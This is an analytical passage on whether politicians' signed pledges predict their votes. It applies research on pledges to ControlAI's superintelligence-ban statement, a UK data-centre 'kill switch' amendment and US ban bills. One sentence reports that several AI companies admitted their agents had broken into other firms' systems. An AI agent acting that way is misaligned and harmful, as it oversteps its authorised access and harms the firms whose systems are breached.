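Opinion outside Parliament made rebellion safer. Most of the public already wanted a referendum, much of the press was sympathetic, and Boris Johnson, then mayor of London, signed the pledge within ten days of its launch. Conservative activists, who help to choose the party's candidates, were often more hostile to the EU than the party's leaders, so an MP who followed the whip could get into trouble with local members. That offset some of the gain from obeying. The size of the rebellion also protected the rebels, because a leader can't easily end the careers of 81 MPs at once.

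Liberal Democrat activists had also wanted their MPs to oppose fees, so party opinion alone doesn't explain the difference. In 2011, a Conservative could rebel over Europe without much risk of bringing down the government. The referendum motion was not binding, and it failed because the other main parties' leaders opposed it too. Defeat over fees would have wrecked one of the government's central policies and, Porter thought, led to a vote of no confidence.

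The UK did get its referendum in 2016, and lgonza credits the People's Pledge with contributing. If the pledge did contribute, it was probably by showing party leaders how many MPs and voters wanted a referendum. Before the vote, David Cameron suspended collective responsibility on the question so that ministers could campaign for either side.

### Labour's promise on AI

Labour's 2024 manifesto promised binding AI regulation, and ControlAI's British signers ask the government to keep that promise. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, postponed the bill that was supposed to follow, officially to prepare a broader package. Transformer's *Britain’s new AI minister actually ‘gets’ AI* reports that some people suspected he also wanted to avoid angering the Trump administration, which objects to foreign rules for American technology companies. A dispute over the use of copyrighted work to train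 AI had already delayed a separate data bill and threatened to hold up this one too. In autumn 2025 the industry expected a consultation within weeks.

That December, more than 100 parliamentarians called for binding rules and the government answered that existing rules were sufficient, according to Digital Watch's *UK lawmakers push for binding rules on advanced AI*. No bill appears to have followed. Burnham has said he will govern on Labour's existing manifesto and not call an early election, so formally the promise still stands. But he has broken up the technology department, and the Institute for Government finds the new split of responsibilities unclear. Cavanaugh and Singer (2026), in *Burnham Has a Narrow Window to Shape UK AI Policy*, describe his main task on AI as balancing growth at home against Britain's dependence on American and Chinese models. That task gives him a reason to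 be wary of regulating those models' developers. In September his government rejected a ban on superintelligence.

Labour can still say that it has until the next election. Unlike the Liberal Democrats in 2010, it can let the promise lapse without any of its MPs having to vote against it. Backbenchers who want to force the issue must propose an amendment or a bill of their own, and they would need many more rebels than the students did. In 2010 the fees increase would have failed if 11 more Liberal Democrats had switched sides. On the 2024 results, defeating a Labour government takes about 90 of its own MPs, even if every opposition party joins them, and ControlAI's list has 25 Labour MPs.

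### Signers in government

There is no documented case of a politician signing ControlAI's statement and then becoming a British minister, though one may have gone unnoticed among the 24 first-time ministers Burnham appointed in July 2026. It has been more common for former ministers, such as Viscount Camrose (Jonathan Berry), to sign after leaving office. Camrose now wants explicit regulation of systems that pose existential risks, with off-switches and independent oversight, according to TechRepublic's *UK Politicians Push for Tougher AI Controls*. He may have changed his mind, or he may be freer to say what he already thought.

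Naomi Long is on the list while serving as Northern Ireland's justice minister. Her case is little evidence about Westminster, because collective responsibility does not apply in Northern Ireland's government, whose parties have to share power even when they disagree. She also has no say over how Britain regulates AI developers.

Kanishka Narayan's career is the nearest thing to a test, although he is not on the list. As a backbencher in late 2024, he told an AI conference that politicians should take both catastrophic and more immediate risks seriously. He joined the government in September 2025 and became minister for AI on 20 July 2026, with responsibility for the AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models, according to the UK government's *The Rt Hon Kanishka Narayan MP*. That day he warned that countries had "a narrow window to decide whether they shape AI or get shaped by it".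 The warning was about national influence, not extinction. But he had mostly talked about spreading AI's benefits before he took office, so one remark is poor evidence that office changed him.

A signer who became a minister would face an awkward decision about whether to stay on the list. Under the Ministerial Code, ministers should avoid becoming associated with outside organisations whose aims may conflict with government policy. The signer could argue that ControlAI's statement only repeats a Labour promise, but this would be hard to sustain while colleagues were saying that existing rules were enough, and harder once ControlAI was campaigning for a ban the government had rejected. The simplest solution would be to ask ControlAI to remove the signer's name.

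## How often legislators vote as they promised

Researchers who have compared large numbers of ordinary promises with later conduct find that legislators keep most of them. Only 21 of the 57 Liberal Democrat MPs who signed the student fees pledge kept it, but famous broken promises are a poor guide to how politicians usually behave because kept promises rarely make the news.

### Questionnaires and roll-call votes

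Before the 1996 elections, candidates for Congress could fill in the National Political Awareness Test, a questionnaire about their policy positions. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Campaign Promises* (Ringquist and Dasse, 2004) compared members' answers on the environment with their roll-call votes in the next Congress. Their votes matched their answers 73% of the time.

On yes-or-no votes, a member who tossed a coin would match their promises half the time, and one who followed the party might do much better. Ringquist and Dasse therefore controlled for party, race, gender, campaign contributions and each member's earlier votes on the environment. Promises still helped to predict votes: among members of the same party with similar records, those who had promised more environmental protection were more likely to vote for it.

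This is better evidence than the comparisons of anti-tax signers in Nevada and Arkansas, which ignored how legislators had voted before. But it doesn't establish that legislators felt bound by their answers to the questionnaire, because a member whose views had recently changed would have answered and voted differently anyway.

*Campaign Promises, Democratic Governance, and Environmental Policy in the U.S. Congress* is more pessimistic, concluding that members "routinely defect" from their environmental promises. The two studies may disagree less than they seem to, since a member who keeps 73% of promises breaks more than a quarter. The second study also found that members were much more likely to break promises to protect the environment than promises to oppose environmental protection. One possible reason is that most voters like pro-environmental promises, while the costs fall on a few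 industries that lobby hard when the bill comes up. Promises to regulate AI developers would face the same pressure.

Swiss MPs kept to their pre-election answers more often. Candidates in Switzerland answer questions on smartvote, a website that shows voters which candidates share their views. In *The Strength of Promissory Representation*, Schwarz, Schädel and Ladner (2009) selected 34 of the questions that later came up in the lower house. In the published article, *Pre-Election Positions and Voting Behaviour in Parliament* (2010), they report that MPs' votes from 2003 to 2009 matched their answers about 85% of the time. Swiss MPs can't bring down their government by voting against it, so keeping an awkward promise is less risky for them than it was for the Liberal Democrats.

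### Campaign themes and later bills

Tracy Sulkin, a political scientist at the University of Illinois, used a looser definition of a promise. According to *Promises, Promises* (Peterson, 2008), her team went through more than 3,000 television ads for about 400 House members and 85 senators elected in 1998, 2000 and 2002. They noted which of 18 issues each candidate raised, then checked which bills the winners introduced or cosponsored. Members who had talked about an issue were much more active on it than members who hadn't.

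Sulkin studied bills rather than votes partly because most legislators have little control over the final text by the time they vote on it, according to the University of Illinois News Bureau. She also wanted to avoid judging whether a bill helped or harmed its cause. Her results therefore show whether legislators worked on the issues they had campaigned on, but not which side they took. By this measure, a candidate who promised to protect the public from AI and then cosponsored a bill to block state AI laws would have followed through.

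Candidates who gave details were no more likely to act than those who spoke vaguely. In an interview with Chamberlain in *Do a candidate's promises match their deeds when elected?*, Sulkin attributes this to candidates becoming specific when the race is close, whatever their interest in the issue. A detailed answer to an organiser's questionnaire is therefore not good evidence of conviction.

Sulkin also found that members in safer seats were often better at following through, apart from a small group who faced almost no opposition. This doesn't fit well with the idea that politicians keep promises mainly because they fear losing their seats. Sulkin thinks members' seats become safer because they keep their promises, which helps them at the next election. These members may also be more skilful politicians who choose themes they know they can act on.

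In *Mechanisms Underlying Promise Keeping* (2012), Sulkin argues that advertisements predict activity when candidates campaign on issues they already care about. This is a selection effect, in which the advertisements reveal members' priorities without changing them.

### Cosponsors who vote against their own bills

Cosponsorship is closer to a signed pledge, since the legislator's name goes on a particular text, but it isn't a promise to vote for that text. The Congressional Research Service's *Sponsorship and Cosponsorship of Senate Bills* warns that cosponsorship "should not be equated with a vote for final passage", because senators may have reasons for signing that are unrelated to the text. But members of Congress cosponsor only 3% to 5% of bills (Schilling, Matthews and Kreitzer, *Timing Their Positions*, 2023), so most cosponsors probably liked the bill before they signed.

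Bernhard and Sulkin (2013), in *Commitment and Consequences*, examined every cosponsorship in the eight Houses from 1989 to the start of 2005 and looked for members who then voted against the bill. They expected this to be rare because legislators rely on each other's signatures when they make deals. A member who goes back on a signature should find colleagues less willing to support that member's own bills. Both who reneged and what happened afterwards fitted this account.

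A legislator's colleagues are much more likely than voters to notice a broken commitment, and they can retaliate within weeks. In the rule G < V + S + C, their distrust adds to the reputational part of C. A pledge to an outside group lacks this protection because no other legislator has given anything in return for it. An organiser could add some of this protection by asking supportive legislators to cosponsor a colleague's amendment, as 11 MPs did for Alex Sobel. The threat of retaliation would be weaker in Britain than in Congress, since few backbenchers have bills of their own that need colleagues' support.

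Sometimes a large number of cosponsors turn against a bill at once. In May 2014 the House passed the USA Freedom Act, a bill to limit government surveillance, by 303 votes to 121. Kirkland and Harden (2016), in *Representation, Competing Principals, and Waffling on Bills in US Legislatures*, point out that 76 of its 152 cosponsors voted against it. If every cosponsor voted, the shares opposing the bill were

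76 ÷ 152 = 50% of cosponsors

(121 − 76) ÷ (303 + 121 − 152) = 17% of other members.

Cosponsors were three times as likely as other members to oppose the bill. House leaders had weakened it before the vote, and many of the cosponsors who voted against it thought it no longer did what they had agreed to support. A researcher who compared only names and votes would count 76 broken commitments, although many of these members were probably more faithful to the original bill than those who voted for the weakened version.

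Kirkland and Harden also studied cosponsors in the lower chambers of 46 state legislatures. Cosponsors were most likely to vote against their own bills when their constituents and party leaders disagreed, particularly if their party held the majority and controlled which bills came to a vote. In 2010, six Republican senators voted against a commission on the national debt that they had cosponsored, after their leader, Mitch McConnell, opposed it.

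### Why parties' records say little about backbenchers

The largest study of promises, *The Fulfillment of Parties' Election Pledges* (Thomson, Royed and colleagues, 2017), compared pledges made by parties in 12 countries with what governments did afterwards. In their 2016 manuscript, which covers slightly fewer elections, Thomson and colleagues found that parties that went on to govern at least partly fulfilled 5,044 of 8,547 pledges, or 59%. In Britain the figure was 494 of 575, or 86%.

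Some of these pledges were easy to keep. Parties had promised to leave something as it was in 755 cases, and did so in 671. For pledges to change something, the rate was

(5,044 − 671) ÷ (8,547 − 755) = 56%.

Britain's high rate comes from five single-party governments between 1974 and 1997. Parties in coalitions keep a smaller share of their pledges, and junior partners keep the smallest, so the British rate would have been a poor guide to the Liberal Democrats in 2010. It is a better guide to Labour's promise of binding AI regulation, because Labour governs alone with a large majority. That record alone suggests the government will do at least something towards the promise. But the rate is an average over hundreds of pledges, including many that ministers were keen to carry out, and successive Labour ministers have been in little hurry to carry out this one.

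A party's record of keeping its promises doesn't carry over to individual MPs on ControlAI's list, because backbenchers control neither the parliamentary timetable nor the whips. Pressure from the whips helps a party keep its promises, but it may make a backbencher break a personal pledge.

Thomson and colleagues also measured policy outcomes rather than individual conduct. They counted a pledge as fulfilled if the promised policy came about, whoever was responsible. In Germany, 45% of opposition parties' pledges were at least partly fulfilled, often perhaps because a governing party wanted the same thing. By that standard, an MP who signed a pledge and then did nothing would get credit if the government acted, but an MP who voted as promised for a bill that failed would not.

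### Designs that could separate selection from binding

The Swiss rate of 85% doesn't show that pledges bind MPs, because MPs may have promised only what they already intended to do. A low rate doesn't rule out a binding effect either. If only ten Liberal Democrats would have opposed higher fees without the pledge, the pledge changed 11 votes, even though most signers broke it.

One way to make progress is to follow the same legislators over time and compare them with similar colleagues who never signed. Suppose signers' support for AI regulation rises from 50% of votes to 65% after they sign, while support among the comparison group rises from 50% to 60%. The estimated effect of signing is

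(65 − 50) − (60 − 50) = 5 points.

Subtracting the second change removes the effect of anything that influenced both groups, such as an alarming accident, but not the effect of a change of mind that led some members to sign.

A Swiss voting reform allowed a cleaner comparison of this kind, because members couldn't choose whether it applied to them, whereas they can choose whether to sign a pledge. The upper house changed its procedure so that outsiders could more easily see how each member voted, while the lower house, which votes on the same texts, kept its own. A study that Benesch co-wrote found that upper-house members became significantly less likely to depart from their party's line. This is a risk for organisers, since votes that are easy for a campaign to monitor are also easy for a party to monitor.

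Randomisation deals with selection more directly. In *How Responsive Are Legislators to Policy Information?* (2018), Adam Zelizer reports an experiment in which an employee of a state legislature's Veterans Caucus briefed legislators on randomly chosen bills. Legislators were 60% more likely to cosponsor bills selected for briefings. When the briefing pointed out a drafting flaw in one bill, legislators became less likely to cosponsor or vote for it. The favourable briefings persuaded legislators already inclined to support a bill, but not those unlikely to support it.

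Even experiments can leave considerable uncertainty. *Supplementary Materials for “Is Position-Taking Contagious?”* (2018) describes one in which staff briefings raised support by 16.7 percentage points on the simplest estimate. After Zelizer adjusted for differences between bills and between legislators, the estimate fell to 4.4 points, too small to distinguish from zero. The corresponding estimates for briefings by outside advocates were 1.4 and 0.7 points.

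These experiments tested information, not signatures. ControlAI could test signatures by briefing every politician as usual and then tossing a coin to decide whether to ask for a name. It would have to compare everyone it asked with everyone it didn't, because the people who agree to sign are a self-selected group. If half of those asked signed, and the asked group later supported a bill 5 points more often, then signing would have changed the signers' votes by about

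5 ÷ 0.5 = 10 points.

The test would need a large legislature or many votes. With 150 politicians in each group and about 30% support for the bill, a gap of up to 10 points between the groups could easily be due to chance. Signing would have to change support among signers by about 20 points before anyone could be confident it had any effect.

### The Big Ask and the Climate Change Act

Past campaigns cannot be rerun as experiments, but some show what a long list of names achieved. lgonza describes the Big Ask, run by the environmental group Friends of the Earth, as widely considered the gold standard of British advocacy. It began in May 2005 with help from the singer Thom Yorke, and a coalition of more than 100 organisations supported it. In all, 412 MPs, or 64% of the Commons, signed an early day motion urging the government to introduce a climate bill that would cut carbon dioxide emissions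 by 3% a year. In November 2008 Britain became the first country to set legally binding national limits on its emissions.

Party competition helped the campaign considerably. David Cameron became Conservative leader in December 2005 and used the environment to change his party's image. In September 2006 he called for a climate bill, so Labour risked losing a popular cause to its main opponent. The following month, a review for the Treasury by the economist Nicholas Stern concluded that unchecked climate change would cost far more than preventing it. The government announced its bill two weeks later. It had already committed in 2003 to cutting emissions by 60% by 2050, so the bill gave legal force to an existing goal.

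By the time the Commons held its final vote on the bill, in October 2008, hardly anyone opposed it. MPs passed it by 463 votes to 3, so at least

463 − 412 = 51

of its supporters had never signed the motion. All three main parties were in favour, and an MP's signature said almost nothing about how that MP would vote that a guess based on party would not have said as well.

If the signatures mattered, it was two years earlier, when ministers were deciding whether to introduce a bill. Because a majority of the Commons had signed, ministers knew that the bill would pass and that opponents might take the credit if the government delayed. Friends of the Earth also had a draft ready, and one of its campaigners, Bryony Worthington, joined the officials who wrote the government's version. The motion had called for a cut every year, but the Act set limits for five-year periods instead, and most signers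 were content to vote for that.

### The nuclear freeze and the MX missile

In May 1983, many members of the US House of Representatives voted for a nuclear freeze and then voted to fund a new nuclear missile. The American freeze campaign wanted the United States and the Soviet Union to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. On 4 May the House passed a resolution in favour of a freeze by 278 votes to 149. On 24 May it voted by 239 to 186 to release money for developing and testing the MX, a missile that carried ten warheads.

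The House has 435 members, so at least

278 + 239 − 435 = 82

voted for both.

They could defend this by pointing to the text of the resolution, which the Senate never passed. It called for a mutual and verifiable freeze, which the president would have to negotiate with the Soviet Union. Until the two countries reached an agreement, the United States could go on building weapons. During weeks of debate, members had also amended the resolution so that a freeze could lapse if reductions in weapons didn't follow.

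Some members went further and argued that the MX would help arms control, because the Soviet Union would have little reason to negotiate if Congress cancelled the missile without getting anything in return. In April a presidential commission led by Brent Scowcroft, a former national security adviser, had recommended deploying 100 of the missiles while developing a smaller, single-warhead missile, which the commission thought would be less likely to tempt either side to strike first. A group of moderate Democrats, including Les Aspin and Al Gore, offered to support the MX if President Reagan took a more flexible position in arms talks.

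The argument was coherent, and some members no doubt believed it. But the freeze campaign existed to stop weapons like the MX, and a member who wanted to please worried constituents without looking weak on defence had a strong reason to vote for both the freeze and the MX. Members risked nothing by supporting the freeze resolution, because it didn't stop any programme or close any factory. Campaigners later did better with a demand that was harder for members to reinterpret. In 1985 Congress limited the MX to 50 missiles, half the number Reagan wanted.

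Signers of ControlAI's Canadian statement could defend themselves in the same way. An MP could call for an international prohibition on superintelligence and still vote to give public money to an AI developer, arguing that no prohibition exists yet.

### When a signature predicts a vote

How well a signed pledge predicts a vote depends on how narrowly the pledge describes that vote, what the signer would give up by keeping the pledge, whether the signer's party agrees, and how soon the vote comes.

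| Commitment | Did the text cover the vote? | Cost of keeping it | Party leaders | Time until the vote | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liberal Democrats' pledge on student fees | Yes, exactly | High | Wanted signers to break it | About seven months after the election | 21 of 57 kept it |
| Cosponsorship of the USA Freedom Act | Only the original version | Moderate | Backed a weaker version | About seven months after its introduction | Half of cosponsors voted against the bill |
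| Early day motion for a climate bill | Broadly | Low | All three main parties in favour | Up to three and a half years | Bill passed by 463 to 3 |
| House resolution for a nuclear freeze | No, until a treaty existed | High for members worried about looking weak | Democrats divided, Republican president in favour of the MX | 20 days | At least 82 members voted for both |

Legislators seem most likely to vote as they promised when their party agrees with the pledge and keeping it requires little sacrifice. The climate motion was the least precise about the final law, and signers waited longest for the vote, yet almost everyone voted in favour. A signature is also least likely to have changed anything under those two conditions, because the signer's party would have asked for the same vote anyway.

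Narrow wording matters more when the party disagrees with the pledge. Signers of the fees pledge had no respectable way to support the increase, and most of the backbenchers kept it. The freeze resolution still allowed members to fund the missile, which suggests that a vote soon after a pledge is of little use if the pledge doesn't cover it.

A long gap between a promise and the vote does harm mainly because it gives other people time to change the choice legislators face. House leaders rewrote the Freedom Act, and the coalition cut universities' funding before asking MPs to raise fees. Asking MPs to promise their vote for a particular amendment in the week before the vote would avoid most of this problem, because the wording would be final and they would know what their party wanted. Fewer MPs would sign, though, because by then the whips would also be asking for their votes.

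## What lawmakers who signed AI pledges have done since

Politicians on ControlAI's British list have led debates in the Lords, tabled an amendment, introduced a bill and written to the prime minister. None of this appears to have led to a recorded vote on superintelligence. The signers' activity can be checked, but nobody yet knows how they would vote if their whips told them to oppose a ban.

### Two debates and an amendment

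Lord Fairfax and Lord Hunt, who are both on the list, opened the two Lords debates of January 2026. Debates of this kind end without a vote. A transcript on Westminster Brief, a website that carries parliamentary proceedings, shows one speaker asking the government to consider a moratorium and an international agreement. The speaker accepted that it was a bad time to propose treaties but argued that countries were still making them and that armed forces racing to use AI were taking huge risks.

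In the Commons on 18 March, Alex Sobel tabled new clause 12 to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, a government bill that updates the security rules for essential services and extends them to data centres. The clause would let a secretary of state order the emergency shutdown of a data centre or an AI system running in one. ControlAI helped to draft it and calls it a "kill switch".

To make an order under Sobel's *"Last-resort" powers in respect of data centres and AI models* (2026), the minister would need reasonable grounds to believe that an important computer network had been compromised, that a widely available AI system had contributed to this, and that the result could be catastrophic. The minister would have to report to Parliament within seven days, and the operator could ask the High Court to cancel the order. Data centres would also have to install the necessary equipment and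 hold regular emergency exercises.

The clause mentions superintelligence only near the end, where it requires ministers to publish a report every six months on what might cause such an emergency. Its definition of superintelligence is based on the damage a system could do and matches the one in ControlAI's Canadian statement. ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* says this could be the first legal definition of the term.

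Sobel presented the clause as broader than it is. According to Parallel Parliament's *Preparedness for National Emergencies Debate* (2026), he told the Commons on 2 June that it would cover the development of superintelligent AI in British data centres, and that ministers could act on evidence that something was about to go wrong. But the clause applies only to AI systems that a substantial number of people in the UK, or the providers of essential services, can already use, and only once a network has been compromised. A company training a superintelligence in secret would probably not meet either condition until it was too late.

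An MP could therefore support the clause as a precaution against cyber-attacks without wanting to ban anything. This may have helped Sobel find cosponsors outside ControlAI's list, but it also makes cosponsorship weaker evidence of support for a ban.

### Why the amendment never came to a vote

The Commons debated the clause on 16 June. Sobel told MPs, "I will not be pushing it to a vote" (Hansard, *Parliamentary Debates*, 2026), but he asked the minister to consider adding it to the bill.

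Two other Labour MPs supported him. Luke Myer, whose local council had suffered a serious cyber-attack in 2020, briefly endorsed last-resort powers over data centres. Melanie Ward argued at greater length that humans might lose control of superintelligent systems and currently had no means of switching them off. Ward had resigned as a ministerial aide the month before the debate, so she was free to disagree with ministers. She returned to government in July, and if the same clause came to a vote now, she would have to oppose it or lose her post.

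Kanishka Narayan, the minister replying, said he shared their concerns but did not accept the clause. The bill already allowed ministers to give orders to regulated organisations when a compromised network, or the threat of one, endangered national security. Such an order could require an organisation to "cease using and isolate an AI model". This was a reasonable answer to part of Sobel's case, and the government's power was wider than the clause in one respect, because a threat was enough to trigger it. But Narayan did not say that the power would extend to closing a whole data centre, and it did not come with the equipment and exercises needed for a quick shutdown. He agreed to meet Sobel and Ward at Sobel's request.

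MPs voted on three other amendments that afternoon. Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* gives the results.

| Amendment | For | Against |
|---|---|---|
| A strategy to reduce reliance on foreign technology | 77 | 255 |
| A register of states that threaten British cyber-security | 151 | 258 |
| No sharing of information with countries that cannot guarantee a fair trial | 162 | 246 |

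Clause 12 would almost certainly have failed too. Suppose it had won as many votes as the most popular of the three, and all 25 Labour MPs on ControlAI's list had then switched from the government's side:

162 + 25 = 187 for

246 − 25 = 221 against.

This estimate is generous because it assumes the Conservatives would have supported the clause and every Labour signer would have rebelled. By not forcing a vote, Sobel avoided a heavy defeat and gained a meeting. He also spared Labour signers from choosing between ControlAI and their whips.

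The vote on foreign technology reveals little about MPs' support for the statement, because it had little to do with superintelligence. TheyWorkForYou's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill Remaining Stages* (2026) lists no Labour MP in favour. Four of the Labour MPs who cosponsored clause 12 (Chris Bloore, Dawn Butler, Neil Duncan-Jordan and John McDonnell) voted against, as did Anneliese Dodds, another signer of ControlAI's statement. Plaid Cymru's Ben Lake, also a cosponsor, voted in favour with the rest of his party, and no Conservative voted. All of these MPs were following their parties.

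### The September bill and letter

Sobel introduced his Artificial Superintelligence Bill on 8 September under the Ten Minute Rule, which lets a backbencher make a short speech in favour of a new law. It was a much larger request than clause 12. ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, the draft on which it is based, would prohibit anyone from developing, deploying or operating a superintelligent system in the UK and create powers to monitor AI development.

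Three days later, more than 70 MPs and peers wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, asking him to back the bill and to use Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027 to seek an international agreement (Stan, 2026, *More than 70 UK lawmakers ask Burnham to back a superintelligence ban*). The signatories included 15 former ministers, as well as Robin Butler, who once ran the civil service, and Arlene Foster, a former first minister of Northern Ireland. Roughly one in five signatories had been a minister, which fits the tendency of politicians to speak more freely about AI after they leave office.

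The government said a ban was not the right approach. It also rejected a kill switch, which Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, had revived with an amendment in the Lords. Its reason was that blocking a dangerous model in Britain would do little if the model was still available or being developed elsewhere, according to Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026), which relays a BBC report.

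In June, Narayan had argued that ministers already had most of the power they needed. The new argument was that such a power would not achieve much. This is a strong objection to relying on a national ban, and the letter's signatories had tried to meet it by asking for an international agreement. It is a weaker objection to a kill switch. If an AI system were attacking hospitals from a data centre in London, shutting the centre down could stop the attack even if copies of the system existed abroad.

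Sobel's bill was due for its second reading on Friday 13 November, but no vote appears to have taken place, which is normal for a private member's bill. If time runs out before MPs reach one, a single shout of "Object" postpones it. In a 2025 transcript on Westminster Brief, objections stop one bill after another, including the Climate and Nature Bill. Zero Hour, the campaign behind that bill, had signed up about three times as many MPs and peers for it as had written to Burnham.

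If opponents talk at length, a bill's supporters can force a vote only if at least 100 MPs vote to end the debate. ControlAI's list has 44 MPs, so even if all of them came, Sobel would have to persuade at least 56 others to spend a Friday at Westminster instead of in their constituencies.

### What the government did instead

Ministers still had no AI bill of the kind Labour had promised. When peers asked about AI legislation on 16 July, the minister pointed to a planned "regulation for growth Bill" meant to help Britain benefit from AI, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

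In October the government proposed new powers over AI in the same cyber-security bill that Sobel had tried to amend. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes an amendment of 19 October that would help ministers find out how AI-related security incidents happen and prevent repeats. Later regulations would set out the details, after consultation with industry. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, gives a more dramatic account, in which ministers would gain very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their products.

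The two accounts are compatible if the clause grants wide powers and lets ministers decide later how to use them. The clause is the closest the government has come to what ControlAI's signers asked for, since a duty to submit to inspection is a form of binding regulation. However, it would not ban superintelligence, and a power to investigate incidents is much weaker than a power to shut down a data centre.

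Sobel may deserve some credit for the October amendment. Its aim is similar to that of Clause 12, which would have required ministers to report regularly on the causes of AI emergencies. He had also shown that a bill already before Parliament could include rules on AI, and had secured a meeting with the minister. But by October ministers had a more pressing reason to act, because several AI companies had admitted that their agents had broken into other firms' systems.

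### How many signers went further

Comparing the names on ControlAI's statement, the amendment and the letter gives a rough idea of how many signers took further action. At least five of the amendment's 11 cosponsors are on ControlAI's list: McDonnell, Duncan-Jordan and Brian Leishman from Labour, the Conservative Sir Desmond Swayne, and Lake. At least one cosponsor, Iqbal Mohamed, is not. He was elected as an independent, and the list includes no MPs elected as independents.

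The other five cosponsors were Bloore, Butler, Samantha Niblett and John Whitby from Labour, and George Freeman, a former Conservative science minister. Whether or not they signed the statement, they can only move the total within narrow limits. Including Sobel himself, the share of ControlAI's 44 MPs who put their names to the amendment was

(5 + 1) ÷ 44 = 14% at least

(10 + 1) ÷ 44 = 25% at most.

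| Step | Signers able to take it | Signers who took it | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening a Lords debate in January | 44 peers | 2 | 5% |
| Leading or cosponsoring clause 12 | 44 MPs | 6 to 11 | 14% to 25% |
| Introducing a bill to ban superintelligence | 44 MPs | 1 | 2% |
| Signing the September letter | 88 MPs and peers | 2 to about 70 | 2% to 80% |

The range for the letter is wide because only McDonnell and Lord (Zac) Goldsmith are known to have signed both the letter and the statement. The true figure is probably much closer to the top, since ControlAI published the letter and would naturally have approached its existing supporters first. All the shares are based on ControlAI's public list, which names 88 signers (44 MPs and 44 peers), five fewer than the 93 Westminster signers lgonza counted in May. Including the missing names, or any supporters who joined later, would lower the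 shares slightly.

At least three-quarters of the MPs on the list did not cosponsor an amendment that ControlAI helped write. They did not necessarily oppose it, since some may have joined the list after March and ControlAI may have asked only a few to cosponsor. Ten well-chosen cosponsors from several parties can also help an amendment more than 40 from one party.

Many more signers seem to have been willing to join the letter than the amendment, although the letter called for a ban. A letter takes less work, and peers could sign it. A Labour backbencher could also sign it without disobeying the whips, who control only how MPs vote. Everything else in the table could also be done without disobeying them. Sobel remained a Labour MP in good standing after tabling an amendment the government opposed and introducing a bill it rejected.

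McDonnell is the only politician known to have signed the statement, the amendment and the letter. He seems to be ControlAI's most committed supporter after Sobel, but he would be a poor example of a pledge binding a politician. He had lost the Labour whip for more than a year after voting against the government on child benefit in 2024, so he probably didn't need ControlAI's statement to disagree with ministers.

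### What a vote would have revealed

A division would have shown whether each of the 44 MPs on the list voted for clause 12, voted against it or did neither. A list of cosponsors shows only which MPs chose to back the clause. Signers who did not cosponsor it might have supported it if asked, or might have followed their whips and opposed it.

Without a vote, there is no evidence that the signatures have bound anyone or that they have failed to. Under the rule G < V + S + C, a pledge is tested only when a signer has something to gain by breaking it. Sobel had already said he would not press the clause, so Labour's whips had no reason to pressure signers, signers had nothing to gain by breaking their word, and ControlAI had no breach to publicise.

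A signer's later activity also doesn't show that signing caused it. An MP as interested in the subject as Sobel might have tabled the amendment after a briefing, without signing.

Even a vote on Sobel's bill would leave some doubt about signers who missed it. MPs often miss Friday sittings to work in their constituencies, so a signer might be absent for that reason, out of indifference, or to avoid offending the whips. In the division on foreign technology, held on a Tuesday, 311 MPs did not vote, including 147 from Labour. A vote on an amendment to a government bill would be a better test, because both sides would try to bring in their MPs and Labour signers would face a clear instruction from their party.

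### Access to ministers

Ministers rejected the ban and the kill switch, and they hear from AI companies far more often than from ControlAI. lgonza counted at least 530 industry meetings with ministers from late 2024 to the end of 2025. The technology department held 314 of them, or almost five a week. Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind had 37 meetings with the department, while all organisations outside the industry combined had 28. Twelve AI organisations also hired outside lobbying firms, and some hired several.

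ControlAI had about one meeting with a minister in the same period, and none at the technology department. It spent its time on backbenchers and peers, and held more than 160 meetings in all. A ratio of 530 to 1 between the industry's ministerial meetings and ControlAI's is therefore misleading, because it leaves out most of ControlAI's meetings. Counting them all would give a ratio of about 3 to 1, but that is also misleading, because it compares meetings with ministers to meetings with backbenchers and peers.

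A fair comparison would need figures for both sides at both levels, which don't exist because MPs do not have to disclose whom they meet. The companies may have briefed hundreds of backbenchers too. The published records also omit informal conversations and meetings with ministers' special advisers. They would miss at least one of ControlAI's important contacts, the prime minister's office, which the group has briefed.

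A large number of meetings also doesn't prove that the companies got what they wanted. As lgonza also points out, a minister responsible for technology has to talk to technology firms, about data centres and jobs as well as regulation. Still, a minister who meets the industry every working day will know its objections to a new law in detail, and may have heard the case for a ban only from colleagues in the Commons. This is a reason to think backbench signatures influence the government less than one would expect from their number.

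### Congress

American legislators proposed their own ban soon after Sobel did. Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Greg Casar, a Democrat from Texas, unveiled the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September, according to ABC News' *Sen. Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence, create Dept. of AI* (2026).

Their bill would go well beyond the British one. It would pause the development of advanced AI until a new federal agency had written rules and begun reviewing models. The agency would also supervise the destruction of any superintelligence. Sanders and Casar's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, lists penalties of up to 20 years in prison for individuals who break the ban and a "corporate death penalty" for companies.

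The bill's definition of superintelligence is also broad. It covers any system that could match human cognitive performance across a wide range of tasks, or could easily be modified to do so, and any system that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. A politician who had pledged to oppose superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human abilities, could reasonably object that this bill would ban something else. They could also support the ban but refuse to vote for the pause.

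US lawmakers have also proposed an AI Kill Switch Act, which ITPro's *An AI kill switch 'only solves half the problem' with national security* links to incidents involving OpenAI's agents. Neither bill has become law. If the current Congress doesn't pass them before it ends on 3 January 2027, they will lapse and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. The next Congress may be more receptive, since Democrats will control both chambers and decide which bills get a hearing, but President Trump could still veto any bill it passes.

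Outsiders can't tell from the two bills whether earlier pledges influenced members of Congress. ControlAI publishes no list of its American supporters to compare with the bills' sponsors. The best-known signers of the AI Pact, Dan Osborn and Gina Hinojosa, were candidates without seats in Congress, so they could not have cosponsored either bill. The new Congress will allow an easier test, because any pact signer who won a seat in November can decide whether to cosponsor the bills when they return.

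### Canada and Germany

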